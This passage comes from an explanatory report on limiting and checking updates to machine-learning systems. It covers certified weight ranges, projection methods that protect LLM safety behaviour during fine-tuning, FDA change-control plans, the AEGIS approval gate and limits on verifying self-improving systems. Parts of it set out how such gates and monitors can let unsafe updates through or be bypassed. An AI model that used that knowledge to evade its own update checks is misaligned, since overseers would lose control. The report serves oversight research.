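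Suppose retraining proposes the weights 0.85 and 0.25. The legitimate payment would score 1.10, and the model would wrongly decline it. Clamping lowers the first weight to 0.7 and leaves the second unchanged, so the payment scores 0.95. But the box blocks some harmless updates. Weights of 0.9 and 0.05 would classify both payments correctly, but clamping would change them to 0.7 and 0.1.

When the model learns a second task, it gets a second box, and later updates must stay inside both. If the second task's ranges are 0.65 to 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.6, the overlap is 0.65 to 0.7 and 0.2 to 0.3, which is an eighth of the first box's area. Further tasks can shrink the overlap but never enlarge it. If a third task needs a first weight of at least 0.75, the clamped model can't meet that requirement, and the published procedure stops.

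### From two weights to a network

With one layer, it takes a single line of arithmetic to find the worst score in the box. In a deep network each layer feeds the next, so the researchers use *interval bound propagation*, which carries a lower and an upper limit forward for every number in the network. If a weight lies within $r$ of $w$ and the value it multiplies lies within $q$ of $z$, their product lies within

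$$wz\pm\left(|w|\,q+r\,|z|+r\,q\right).$$

The program adds up these ranges for each unit and applies the activation function to both ends of the result. This works for any activation function whose output never falls as its input rises. At the last layer, the program compares the lowest possible score for the right class with the highest possible score for every other class. If the right class still scores highest, every model in the box classifies that test case correctly. The procedure takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally.

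The bounds are always valid, but they can be much too wide because the method doesn't track which numbers vary together. Suppose a value between 0.9 and 1.1 travels unchanged along two paths, and the last layer subtracts one copy from the other. The true answer is always 0, but the interval method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. This overestimate grows in deeper and wider networks.

To enlarge the box, the program works with the expression

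$$L(\alpha,\lambda)=|T(\alpha)|+\lambda\left(\delta-\hat\phi_{\text{IBP}}(\alpha)\right),$$

where $\alpha$ holds the limits of the box, $|T(\alpha)|$ is its size and $\hat\phi_{\text{IBP}}$ is the interval bound on the average error. The multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a price for breaking the requirement. The program alternates between two steps, which is why the method is called primal-dual. It adjusts the box to increase $L$, then raises the price if the error bound exceeds $\delta$ and lowers it if there is room to spare. The search may settle on a box that is only locally the best. It also needs a smooth measure, so it uses the probability that the model gives to the right class, and the program computes the final certificate from actual accuracy.

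A larger box is not always more useful, because the search can enlarge a box by freeing weights that hardly affect the output while freezing the ones the next task needs. In the researchers' tests, boxes from early in the search worked best for the next task. The program therefore saves several boxes during the search and chooses among them when an update arrives.

### What 1,000 test cases can certify

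The requirement concerns all data from the original task, but a certificate rests on a finite sample. The paper corrects for this with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one. For $N$ independent test cases and confidence $1-\beta$, the measured error must lie below the limit by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}} .$$

With 1,000 test cases and 95% confidence, the margin is about 3.9 percentage points, so certifying an error of at most 10% requires a bound of at most 6.1% on the test cases. With 4,000 cases, the margin would be about 1.9 points.

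One margin can cover every model in the box because the interval bound assumes the worst model for each test case. But this works only if the box is fixed before the certifying cases are used. If the program fits the box to those cases, the box may suit them better than it suits new ones.

The paper calls for evaluation cases held out from training, but its published algorithm trains the model and fits the box on the same data set, and it describes no third sample for the certificate. The certificate is then still a proof about the cases in the sample, but the 95% claim about new cases doesn't follow from it.

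The remedy is to fit the box on one sample and certify it on a fresh one. Saving several boxes requires a larger margin if the program may later use any of them, because all their certificates must then hold at once. The Split-MNIST settings allow for ten saved boxes, and dividing the 5% risk equally among them raises the margin for 1,000 cases from 3.9 to about 5.1 percentage points.

An outside checker could supply the fresh sample. The checker would need the network and the box, but would not need to see the training data or trust the training algorithm. Checking an update to the weights would then only require comparing each weight with its range.

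### Certified and actual accuracy

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on image and text classifiers:

| Experiment | Sequence of tasks | Weights that could change |
|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST | Five pairs of handwritten digits | A whole small network |
| Split-CIFAR | Pairs of object classes in photographs | The classifier at the end of a pre-trained network |
| Hate speech | One collection of online comments, then one of five others | One linear layer on a frozen language model |
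| Sentiment | English texts, then other languages | One linear layer on a frozen language model |

For Split-CIFAR, the main text describes the classifier as a single linear layer and the appendix as a small multi-layer network.

The paper plots certified and actual accuracy without listing the values, so they can only be compared roughly. In the hate-speech and sentiment tests, the certified minimum accuracy on the original task was well above a trivial level, and the updated classifiers exceeded it. Accuracy on the new task sometimes fell slightly. In other cases it matched or exceeded that of elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard method that penalises changes to important weights but provides no guarantee.

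In the Split-CIFAR test where the model had to tell animals from other objects as the pictures changed, the certified minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy reached by methods without guarantees. This is expected because the minimum covers the worst possible update within the certified weight ranges, while the other methods' results come from the updates the researchers ran.

A box can greatly limit what a model learns. In the paper's Split-MNIST setting where the model must tell apart all the digits it has seen so far, a model inside an ordinary box reached only 20% accuracy on the second pair of digits. When the researchers used sample data from the second task to choose which weights to leave free and froze the other 82.5%, accuracy rose to 73%, though it varied widely between runs. Without data from the future task, the best result was 39%. A useful box therefore depends on knowing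 roughly what the next update is for. If that guess is wrong, the guarantee still holds, but the model may learn very little.

Computing time was a smaller cost. Two Split-MNIST tasks took 43 seconds with the method and 16 seconds with plain training.

### The difficulty with larger models

In a deep network, uncertainty about an early weight grows as it passes through every later layer. The search therefore tends to give early layers almost no room to change, and in a sufficiently deep network they are effectively frozen. The researchers write that their method can accommodate arbitrarily large models, but in their tests with language models, everything except one final layer stayed fixed.

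Guo and colleagues found the damage to refusals in the last layers, which a box usually restricts least. A box certified for refusals would have to restrict those layers too, which may leave little to fine-tune.

No follow-up from 2026 appears to certify all the weights of a large language model. The most direct one, *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026), used small grid worlds. The researchers trained agents by trial and error to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, then trained them again on a second map. They used a rule to label every move that could end in a hole, and certified a box of weights within which the agent always prefers a safe move.

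In the 4×4 test, an agent retrained on a second map without limits still chose safely in 88% of the first map's critical squares, compared with 94% for an agent with EWC and 100% for the clamped agent. All three mastered the second map. But only 10% of the unlimited agent's runs on the first map were safe, because one unsafe choice along the route makes the whole run unsafe. The researchers could list every critical square, so the clamped agent's guarantee needs no correction for sampling, but nobody can list every situation a language model might face.

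Several methods for large language models also use projection but offer no comparable certificate. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes SafeLoRA, which treats the difference between a model's weights with and without safety training as the safe direction. If a fine-tuning update strays too far from that direction, SafeLoRA projects the update onto it. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) restricts updates to directions that barely affect the model's output on a set of harmful prompts.

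Such methods require knowing which weights a model's safety depends on. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of locating these weights, using ten data sets. The regions identified overlapped only to a low or moderate degree, so a projection may protect the wrong weights.

*Reference-Tail Trust* (Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez, 2026) certifies each prediction instead of a range of weights. The method keeps the old model and requires the updated one to give every possible answer at least a fixed fraction of its old probability. If that fraction is 90%, an answer to which the old model gave a 90% probability must keep at least 81%. When the check fails, the system uses the old model's prediction. The limit also applies to the old model's mistakes, so it slows their correction. The researchers tested the method mainly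 on networks that process graphs, such as citations between papers. In their main test, it took 1.42 times as long as running the old model.

### Outside the certificate

A box guarantees only the requirement that somebody wrote down, so one certified for overall accuracy might well contain the faulty fraud model that Aldridge and Krawciw simulated. The certificate also applies only to the original data, so a fraud model can keep its certified accuracy on last year's fraud and miss most of this year's.

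An operator whose agent keeps notes or skills needs a separate gate for them. Mao and colleagues' two checks are a more relevant model for that gate than clamping is.

Enforcement depends on who runs the training. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that a developer could let customers fine-tune a model within a certified region and include this limit in the terms of use. A developer that runs the fine-tuning on its own servers can clamp every update to that region, but a customer who has downloaded the weights can leave out the clamping, and the developer would find out only if it saw the new weights.

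## Medical devices: changes approved in advance

In the bank's experiments and the research on certified weights, the people who built the learning system also chose its limits. A company that sells medical software in the United States can't set those limits alone. It generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews evidence about one version of a device.

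### The regulator's dilemma

The FDA could authorise only the version it has examined, but every significant change would need a new application, and hospitals might keep using a model that its maker already knows how to improve. Or it could authorise a device that is allowed to change, but doctors would rely on software that nobody at the agency has seen.

FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, acknowledged that the traditional way of regulating devices did not suit adaptive algorithms, which keep learning after the sale. Until then, the agency had typically authorised *locked* algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input and change only when the maker releases a new version. With an adaptive algorithm, the same scan could get a different answer in June than in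 March.

The paper distinguished between changes in performance, inputs and intended use. Retraining on more scans from the same kind of patient affects only performance. Making the software work with another manufacturer's CT scanner changes its inputs. Moving from "an aid in diagnosis" to a "definitive diagnosis" changes the intended use and gives the software more decision authority.

The agency proposed that makers use the original application to describe the changes they expect, so that it could review the device and the changes together. It warned that this might require new legal powers. Congress granted them in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the federal device law. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, a maker needs no new application for a change consistent with an FDA-approved *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP). The law covers all medical devices,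 with or without AI.

Section 515C also requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker can't get a weak product authorised by promising to improve it. The FDA may require a plan to set performance requirements and to provide for notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

Many devices reach the US market because the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, known as the predicate. Only the version that the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the device's plan, can serve as a predicate. Otherwise, a rival could win clearance by matching a version that the agency had never examined.

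### What a plan contains

FDA later gave detailed advice in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The agency finalised this guidance in December 2024, and the National Law Review dates the current version to 18 August 2025. The guidance isn't binding, and makers can still apply separately for each significant change instead of submitting a plan.

In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, agency staff went through the three parts of a plan:

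- The **description of modifications** lists each planned change and the performance that the changed device must reach. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises makers to list changes that are specific, limited and verifiable. For software that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, "retrain on images from two more brands of machine without losing sensitivity" might qualify, but "adopt better methods as they appear" would not.
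- The **modification protocol** explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change. Every item in the description needs matching methods and measures here.
- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol reduces the risks.

When an update is ready, the maker checks whether the plan lists it, whether the plan's methods were followed, and whether the update meets the plan's performance targets. If so, the maker releases the update and records the decision in its quality system, the internal procedures it uses to control design and production. The FDA does not review the changed device. If the update fails any of these checks, the ordinary rules apply, which usually require a new application. The maker therefore can't release a retrained model under the plan if it narrowly misses its target,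 even with a good argument for accepting it.

The maker proposes the limit and the FDA must agree to it, which makes the limit external in a way the Santander constraints were not. But the maker runs every check itself, and the FDA has no routine review in which it would notice a badly run test or a generous reading of the result. The agency does regulate the quality systems in which makers keep these records. New US rules for those systems took effect on February 2, 2026, and incorporate the international standard ISO 13485, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* (2026).

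### New uses, automatic updates and separate hospitals

A plan must keep the device within its intended use, as Healthcare Dive reported when the FDA first finalised the guidance. The software for chest X-rays couldn't start diagnosing cancer under a plan for pneumonia. According to the article on biosensors, a plan also doesn't give general permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model. A company that builds a device on a rented language model would therefore struggle to use a plan to accept whatever version its supplier released next.

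Automatic updates are possible in principle. According to National Law Review's *FDA Releases Long-Anticipated Guidance*, the guidance covers both changes made by people and changes the software makes by itself, or "continuous learning". The maker must state in the plan which kind each change is, according to Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*. For an automatic change, the maker would have to turn the tests and pass marks into an automatic check that blocks any update that fails, without a person having to judge the results at the time.

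The plan must also state whether a change will be the same at every clinical site or vary between them. Local versions can suit local patients better, but they require more checking. If 50 hospitals each retrain the same device on their own patients' data, 50 different models are in use under one name, and a test at one hospital is weak evidence about the others.

Doctors need to know that the software may change. The label should state that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024). The maker should then update the label to describe each change it carries out.

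### Few makers use them

The FDA authorised 794 AI-enabled devices from 2023 to 2025, and only 43 of them (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan. The agency granted the first of these plans in the third quarter of 2023. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) searched FDA databases for these devices and published the results in a *JAMA Health Forum* research letter, *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. The figures here are taken from Eglovitch (2026), *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

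The researchers checked each plan for the four elements that the FDA recommends. They found a list of modifications in 90% of plans, a modification protocol in 83%, a scheme for notifying users in 74% and an impact assessment in 72%. All four were present in 72%. These figures cover only what the public can read, and the FDA may have received more.

Of the plans with a notification scheme, 70% used changes to the label or instructions, 33% used messages in the software and 30% used direct correspondence. A doctor who doesn't reread the instructions could easily miss a change announced only there.

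Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and attribute it to barriers not yet identified. One plausible barrier is that makers must specify their changes and pass marks before they know what they will want to change. Some makers may also see little need for a plan, because minor changes don't require an application. The other 751 devices may therefore have changed too, either in minor ways or through new applications.

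### Fibresolve's second version

The lung software Fibresolve is one of the few devices with a published account of an update made under a pre-approved plan. Its maker, IMVARIA, designed it to recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause, on CT scans. More than 200 other lung diseases can resemble IPF, and doctors sometimes need a risky surgical biopsy to tell them apart. In 2024 the FDA authorised version 1 as an aid to diagnosis before invasive tests, and with it a plan for later changes.

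Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). Version 2 combines the results of both networks. If the additional information is missing, the software uses version 1.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF. The study measured *sensitivity*, the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags, and *specificity*, the share of patients without it whom the software does not flag. Version 2 had to meet the same overall targets as version 1 and pass a non-inferiority test.

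An ordinary statistical test starts from the assumption that two versions perform equally well. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new version is worse by at least a fixed amount, the *non-inferiority margin*, and the data have to rule that out. If $d$ is the new version's result minus the old one's and $\delta$ is the margin, the new version passes when

$$d_{\text{low}}>-\delta ,$$

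where $d_{\text{low}}$ is the lower end of the confidence interval for $d$. A small, imprecise study has a wide interval and will often fail, so a maker can't pass by testing too few patients. IMVARIA's plan set the margin at 10 percentage points.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (83 patients with IPF) | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
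| Specificity (217 patients without IPF) | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Both intervals lie well above −10, so version 2 passed. Both also include zero, so the comparison doesn't establish that version 2 is better. Version 2 found three more cases of IPF than version 1 and raised three fewer false alarms. The two versions disagreed on ten patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was right on eight and version 1 on two. The update therefore introduced two new errors, which is few compared with those in the software updates that Sheng and Lu examined.

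The gain was just as small on the 137 thin-slice scans, the type IMVARIA intends the software to use. Version 2 found 23 of the 40 IPF cases in this group, up from 22. Among patients whose lung function was still good, both versions found only 11.8% of the cases, so the additional information did not help detect early disease.

### How strict was the test?

A margin of 10 points is large for software that finds 41% of cases. A new version could pass with a true sensitivity just above 31%, and would then find almost a quarter fewer patients than version 1. The researchers derived the margin from the lower end of version 1's confidence interval, 31.0%. The interval measures how uncertain the original result was, but it doesn't establish that such a loss is acceptable for patients.

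With an equally wide interval, version 2 could have found four fewer cases than version 1 and still passed the non-inferiority test. But the plan's overall targets were stricter, and required sensitivity to be significantly above 30%. When tested on all 83 IPF patients at the usual 5% level, a version must find at least 33 cases to meet that target. Version 1 had found 34, so a version that found four fewer would have failed. A fixed target also limits the losses that can build up over repeated approvals, because it stays in place however many versions follow.

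IMVARIA ran the comparison, and its staff are among the paper's authors. The company had already tested version 1 on the same 300 patients. None of them were in the training data for version 2, but the company developed it after seeing how version 1 had done on this group, and such knowledge can influence design choices even when nobody intends it to. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that the study isn't a new, independent validation, but they defend reusing the cohort as far more efficient than running a new clinical study for every version.

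That defence is reasonable for one small change, and comparing both versions on the same patients gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them. The defence gets weaker each time the maker reuses the test, because the maker learns more about it. The scans also came from registries and trials that collected patients between 2005 and 2018, so a good result can't show whether the software still suits the patients and scanners of 2026.

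### AEGIS: four decisions and an alarm

The FDA's database of incident reports doesn't fill this gap, because a gradual decline in accuracy isn't a reportable event. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) points out this problem and presents a system that evaluates each retrained model and monitors the one in use. The researchers, most of them at Swedish institutions, designed it to help device makers carry out change plans.

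AEGIS keeps a fixed test set that never enters the training data. When a new batch of patients arrives, the system uses it to check for changes and later adds it to the training data. For each retrained model, AEGIS goes through four possible decisions in order:

1. **REJECT** if the model falls below a safety floor on the fixed test set.
2. **CLINICAL REVIEW** if it is only just above the floor, or has lost too much compared with a fixed reference.
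3. **CONDITIONAL APPROVAL** if it passes those checks but the patient data have shifted moderately, in which case the model needs closer monitoring.
4. **APPROVE** if it passes everything.

AEGIS has a separate ALARM for the model already in use, so it can approve a new model and raise an alarm about the old one at the same time.

The researchers tested AEGIS on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using intensive-care records. The fixed test set had 4,067 patients. The first model's sensitivity, 0.723, served as the reference. A model was to be rejected if its sensitivity was below 0.65, and it needed clinical review if its sensitivity was below 0.66 or more than 0.015 below the reference. In the later rounds, the researchers altered the data to test whether AEGIS responded as intended.

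| Iteration | Data | Sensitivity | Drift score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | New patients from the same hospital | 0.753 | 0 | APPROVE |
| 6 | Patients from another hospital | 0.809 | 0.412 | CONDITIONAL APPROVAL |
| 7 | Clean new batch, contaminated training data | 0.702 | 0 | CLINICAL REVIEW |
| 8 | 100 records with extreme distortions | 0.697 | 1 | APPROVE and ALARM |
| 10 | 25,000 records with corrupted labels and measurements | 0.428 | 1 | REJECT and ALARM |

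Iteration 7 shows why a safety floor alone is not enough. The model scored well above the 0.65 floor but 0.021 below the reference, more than the 0.015 allowed, so AEGIS sent it to clinicians. In the researchers' comparison, a simpler system with only the floor would have approved it.

AEGIS's approval in iteration 8 is harder to defend. The new model's sensitivity was lower than that of the model AEGIS had just sent for review, and 0.026 below the reference. Afdideh and colleagues write that the iteration 8 model passed all deployment checks, but their comparison of simpler versions of AEGIS shows that the floor and reference rules alone would have sent it to review. They attribute the different result to the alarm channel, which includes a "gold-standard deferral". They also argue that an alarm about the old model strengthens the case for deploying a new one.

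That argument depends on the new model being better, but on the fixed test set it found 69.7% of sepsis cases, compared with 75.3% for the last fully approved model, from iteration 5. The new model also raised fewer false alarms, and a hospital would probably want a clinician to review that trade-off. An outside reviewer should therefore examine how the rules of such a gate interact, because rules that are sensible separately can together let through a model that one of them would have stopped.

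In iteration 10, corrupted records made up more than half of the training data, and the new model missed 57% of sepsis cases. AEGIS rejected it and raised an alarm about the old model, which had failed on the same corrupted batch. The new model's ROC-AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, was still 0.912, compared with 0.922 for the first model. A gate that relied on this measure might have accepted the new model.

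A second test used brain scans and real differences between groups of patients. Each new model had to match the last approved one, so the required score rose with each improvement. The model's score for outlining tumours reached 0.742 at iteration 7. AEGIS then rejected the next five models, although all scored above the safety floor of 0.676. These results show that the rules can operate on two very different kinds of medical data, but not that the thresholds are right, because the researchers chose them for illustration and did no clinical evaluation.

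### How many patients a check needs

The altered batches in the sepsis test were easy to recognise. The researchers also tested whether AEGIS would detect an ordinary difference by giving it unaltered batches from two hospitals. It compared 34 patient features, such as vital signs, with data from the first hospital. The published drift scores appear to be the share of features that had changed noticeably, since 14 of 34 gives the 0.412 in iteration 6. A score of 0.30 or more counted as drift.

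The system never reached that threshold with batches of 100 patients from the second hospital. It reached it in 11% of batches of 200 patients and in all batches of 500. It raised no false alarms at any batch size in 100 batches from the first hospital, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Part of the difficulty is the threshold. With 100 patients per batch, every batch from the second hospital scored higher than every batch from the first, so a lower threshold would have separated them. But the score for the same difference between hospitals rises with batch size, from an average of 0.153 with 100 patients to 0.538 with 1,000, so a fixed threshold represents a different amount of change at each batch size. A maker would have to choose the threshold and batch size together, then test them at hospitals that weren't used to choose them.

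An intensive-care unit that admits 100 suitable patients a month would need five months to collect a batch of 500. Twenty such units could collect it in about a week by pooling their patients, but a change at one hospital might then go unnoticed in the combined data. Local versions make it harder to collect enough patients, because each version needs its own.

Checking accuracy can require still more patients. For a non-inferiority test on sensitivity, the approximate number of patients with the disease is

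$$n\approx\left(\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)\,s}{\delta}\right)^2 ,$$

where $\delta$ is the margin and $s$ measures how much the two versions' results vary from patient to patient. Setting $z_\alpha=1.645$ and $z_\beta=0.84$ gives a version that is worse by the full margin a 5% chance of passing, and an equally good version an 80% chance. The Fibresolve interval implies that $s$ is about 0.24. A margin of 10 points then takes about 36 patients with IPF, a margin of 5 points about 142, and a margin of 2 points nearly 890. Since 28% of the Fibresolve cohort had IPF, the 2-point margin would take roughly 3,200 patients in all.

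The correct diagnosis also takes time. In the Fibresolve cohort, the median patient waited 213 days between the first assessment and the final diagnosis. A maker testing an update on patients who arrived this month would wait about seven months for half of the diagnoses. AEGIS's drift score avoids this delay because it uses only the patients' measurements, but for the same reason it can't detect a change in how those measurements relate to the disease. For example, a new treatment might alter the warning signs of sepsis while the overall mix of measurements stays much the same.

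A clinical model can therefore learn much faster than anyone can check it on new patients. A hospital lacks the constant stream of user reactions that Cursor has. It could retrain the model every night and run each version against a fixed test set, but this would mostly measure performance on past patients. To get evidence about current patients, the hospital would have to wait weeks or months between updates, depending on how common the disease is and how quickly doctors can confirm it.

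### China keeps algorithms locked

China's National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) does not allow a medical device to learn while in use, as Liu and Yu (2026) explain in *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. A maker can still release new versions of a locked algorithm, and the NMPA's review depends on what has changed.

In China, a maker that changes the algorithm itself must normally apply for a new review. A maker that only retrains the same algorithm on additional data needs a review if the change in performance from the last registered version is statistically significant. Otherwise, it can handle the change within its own quality system. Fibresolve's second version added a network, so it would presumably need a new review there however well it performed.

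Under the Chinese rule for retraining, a serious loss of performance could count as a minor change if the test is too small for the loss to be statistically significant. Suppose a maker tests an update on 20 patients with the disease and it misses two more than its predecessor, a 10-point loss in sensitivity. With the same variation as in the Fibresolve comparison, this loss would not be significant, but the update would clearly fail a non-inferiority test with a 10-point margin. Makers therefore have a reason to test more patients under a non-inferiority test, but fewer under the Chinese rule taken alone.

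The two countries differ less in practice than in their rules. Most AI devices on the US market are also locked between releases, and few have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Afdideh and colleagues note that the EU has no equivalent of the PCCP for medical devices. Its AI Act does, however, contain a clause on planned changes.

China has one arrangement that would address the main weakness of the Fibresolve comparison. The NMPA has created a category of certified "assessment datasets" that the maker can't access. A qualified independent laboratory runs the test on them, so the maker can't tune its model to the test patients or choose how to report the result. But the NMPA doesn't require makers to use these datasets, and Liu and Yu found that most of the published review summaries don't state whether the maker used one.

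## Approving one update after another: what statistics and logic allow

A non-inferiority test lets a new version be slightly worse than its reference, so the total loss allowed over a series of updates depends on which version is the reference. Suppose a model finds 90% of cases and the margin is 10 percentage points, as in Fibresolve's plan. If each version is compared with the one before it, the share of cases found can fall by 50 points over five approvals, to 40%. If every version is compared with the original, the loss is limited to 10 points, however many updates follow. AEGIS used a fixed reference of this kind in its sepsis test.

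Statisticians call this gradual loss *bio-creep*. The term comes from drug trials, where researchers may compare each new drug with the most recently accepted one instead of the original treatment. Software makes the problem worse because a company can propose a new version every week.

### What to compare a new version with

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated several approval policies. They counted a new version as acceptable if it was at most 5 points worse than its reference on both sensitivity and specificity, and better on at least one.

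In one simulation, each proposed update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. Two such updates leave both measures 1.25 points lower, even though each update looks like a reasonable trade. Both measures fell from about 0.79 to about 0.72 under a policy that compared each proposal with the last approved version, but stayed at 0.78 under a policy that always compared with the original.

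The fixed reference did worse in another simulation, where proposals improved for fifteen rounds and then alternately declined and improved for ten rounds at a time. The original model scored 0.70 on both measures. The policy with the fixed reference approved more than 40 versions and finished at 0.75, while the policy that compared each proposal with the last approved version finished at 0.80. A fixed reference protects only the original level of performance, so later gains can be lost.

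As a remedy, Feng and colleagues propose comparing each new version with every version approved so far. They also limit how often chance results lead to a bad approval. One of their policies keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds at or below 0.2. Each test uses up part of this allowance, which becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. A more generous policy adds to the allowance whenever a version proves better than the previous benchmark. Both policies finished at about 0.78 in the first simulation and 0.80 in the other.

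This protection slows down good updates. When every proposal was a real improvement of 4 points, average sensitivity over the whole run was 0.753 under the stricter policy, 0.771 under the policy that compared each proposal only with the last version, and 0.790 under the policy that approved everything.

The guarantee also covers only a window of rounds, not the whole life of the device. An allowance of 0.2 per 15 rounds permits up to 20 bad approvals, on average, over 1,500 rounds. With an infinitely long window, the policy would use up its allowance and never get it back, so approvals would dwindle. Feng and colleagues conclude that neither of their policies can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

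### When the data change too

These policies assume that new patients resemble earlier ones. When Feng and colleagues simulated a population in which the better of two versions kept changing, their stricter policy ended with a model that scored 0.63, while the model that was never updated scored 0.77.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) lets the model abstain and counts each abstention as a fixed loss. In a hospital, this loss could be the cost of leaving the case to a doctor. The method runs several approval strategies side by side, from approving everything to always abstaining, and gives more weight to those with smaller recent losses. Because one strategy always abstains, the average loss can't exceed the loss from abstaining by more than a set margin, provided the data don't shift too far between rounds.

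The margin in Feng's simulations was 60% of the abstention cost, so the guarantee would have permitted an average loss 1.6 times that of never using the model. Actual results were much better. On intensive-care records from 2009 to 2019, the loss of a model that predicted deaths rose from 0.08 to 0.10 when the model was left unchanged. Feng's method kept the average loss at about 0.08 and gradually moved towards approving every update, a policy that would have given an average of 0.075. But the method needs the correct answer for every monitored case before the next round, so the rounds would have to be very long for a disease that takes months to diagnose.

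### Reusing one test set

A maker that can't collect new cases for every update will be tempted to reuse old ones. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) examines how much harm this can do. Four of its six authors worked at the FDA.

In one simulation, a developer starts with the best possible model, so every change makes it worse. The developer tries 50 changes on the same 100 test cases and learns only whether each one passed. Whenever a change passes, the developer pushes further in the same direction. Each test on its own has a 10% chance of approving a bad change, but the chance of approving at least one over the whole series was 75%. The tests indicated that ROC-AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

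A safer procedure still answers only yes or no, but it also accounts for everything the developer could have tried in response. The number of possible situations doubles with each answer, so a series of 15 updates contains $2^{15}-1=32{,}767$ possible tests. Dividing a 10% error allowance equally among them leaves about three in a million for each, a threshold that few updates can meet with a small test set.

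Feng and colleagues found rules that waste less of the allowance. When an update passes, its share of the allowance moves to later tests. The calculation can also account for the fact that successive versions of a model make many of the same mistakes. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 mostly good updates, equal division approved two updates on average, recycling the allowance approved 4.5, and the best method approved 5.5. The best method requires the developer to state in advance how it would update the model if it ignored the test results.

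Someone has to enforce the yes-or-no rule, because a maker that runs its own test sees every wrong answer, as IMVARIA could when it reused the data from its 300 patients. An independent laboratory with a sealed data set, like those China has certified, could tell the maker only whether the update passed.

### Two conditions for an endless series

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether any gate can limit the total risk forever and still let a system keep changing. For update number $n$, the *false acceptance rate* $\delta_n$ is the probability that the gate accepts the update if it is unsafe. The true acceptance rate $t_n$ is the probability that the gate accepts it if it is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions:

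$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\delta_n<\infty ,\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}t_n=\infty .$$

The condition on the left requires a finite *risk budget*, the total false acceptance probability allowed over the series. A constant error rate violates this condition. If the rate stays at 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 unsafe updates gets through is 63%, and it approaches certainty as the number of unsafe updates grows. The condition on the right excludes gates that stay safe by eventually rejecting everything. $t_n$ counts safe updates whether or not they make the system better, although Scrivens calls the accepted updates improvements.

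The theorem is about *classifier gates*, which classify a proposed update by whether its measurements look more like those of safe updates or unsafe ones. The crucial assumption, overlap, is that unsafe updates can produce any set of measurements that safe updates can. The proof has four steps.

1. Let $A_n$ be the measurements that the gate accepts, $P^-$ the distribution of measurements among unsafe updates, and $R$ the ratio of a measurement's probability among safe updates to its probability among unsafe ones. Then $t_n=\int_{A_n}R\,dP^-$. Hölder's inequality splits this integral in two, for any $\alpha>1$:
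$$t_n\le\left(\int_{A_n}R^{\alpha}\,dP^-\right)^{1/\alpha}\delta_n^{\,1-1/\alpha}.$$
2. Extending the remaining integral from $A_n$ to all possible measurements can only make it larger. It then becomes a constant $C$, which depends on how different safe and unsafe updates look but not on the gate.
3. With $\beta=1-1/\alpha$, this gives $t_n\le C\,\delta_n^{\beta}$. Lowering the false acceptance rate therefore lowers the ceiling on the true acceptance rate.
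4. Suppose that the false acceptance rate falls according to a power law, $\delta_n\le c/n^p$ with $p>1$. Then $\sum t_n\le C\,c^{\beta}\sum n^{-p\beta}$, which is finite if $p\beta>1$. A large enough $\alpha$ ensures this, as long as $C$ is still finite for that $\alpha$.

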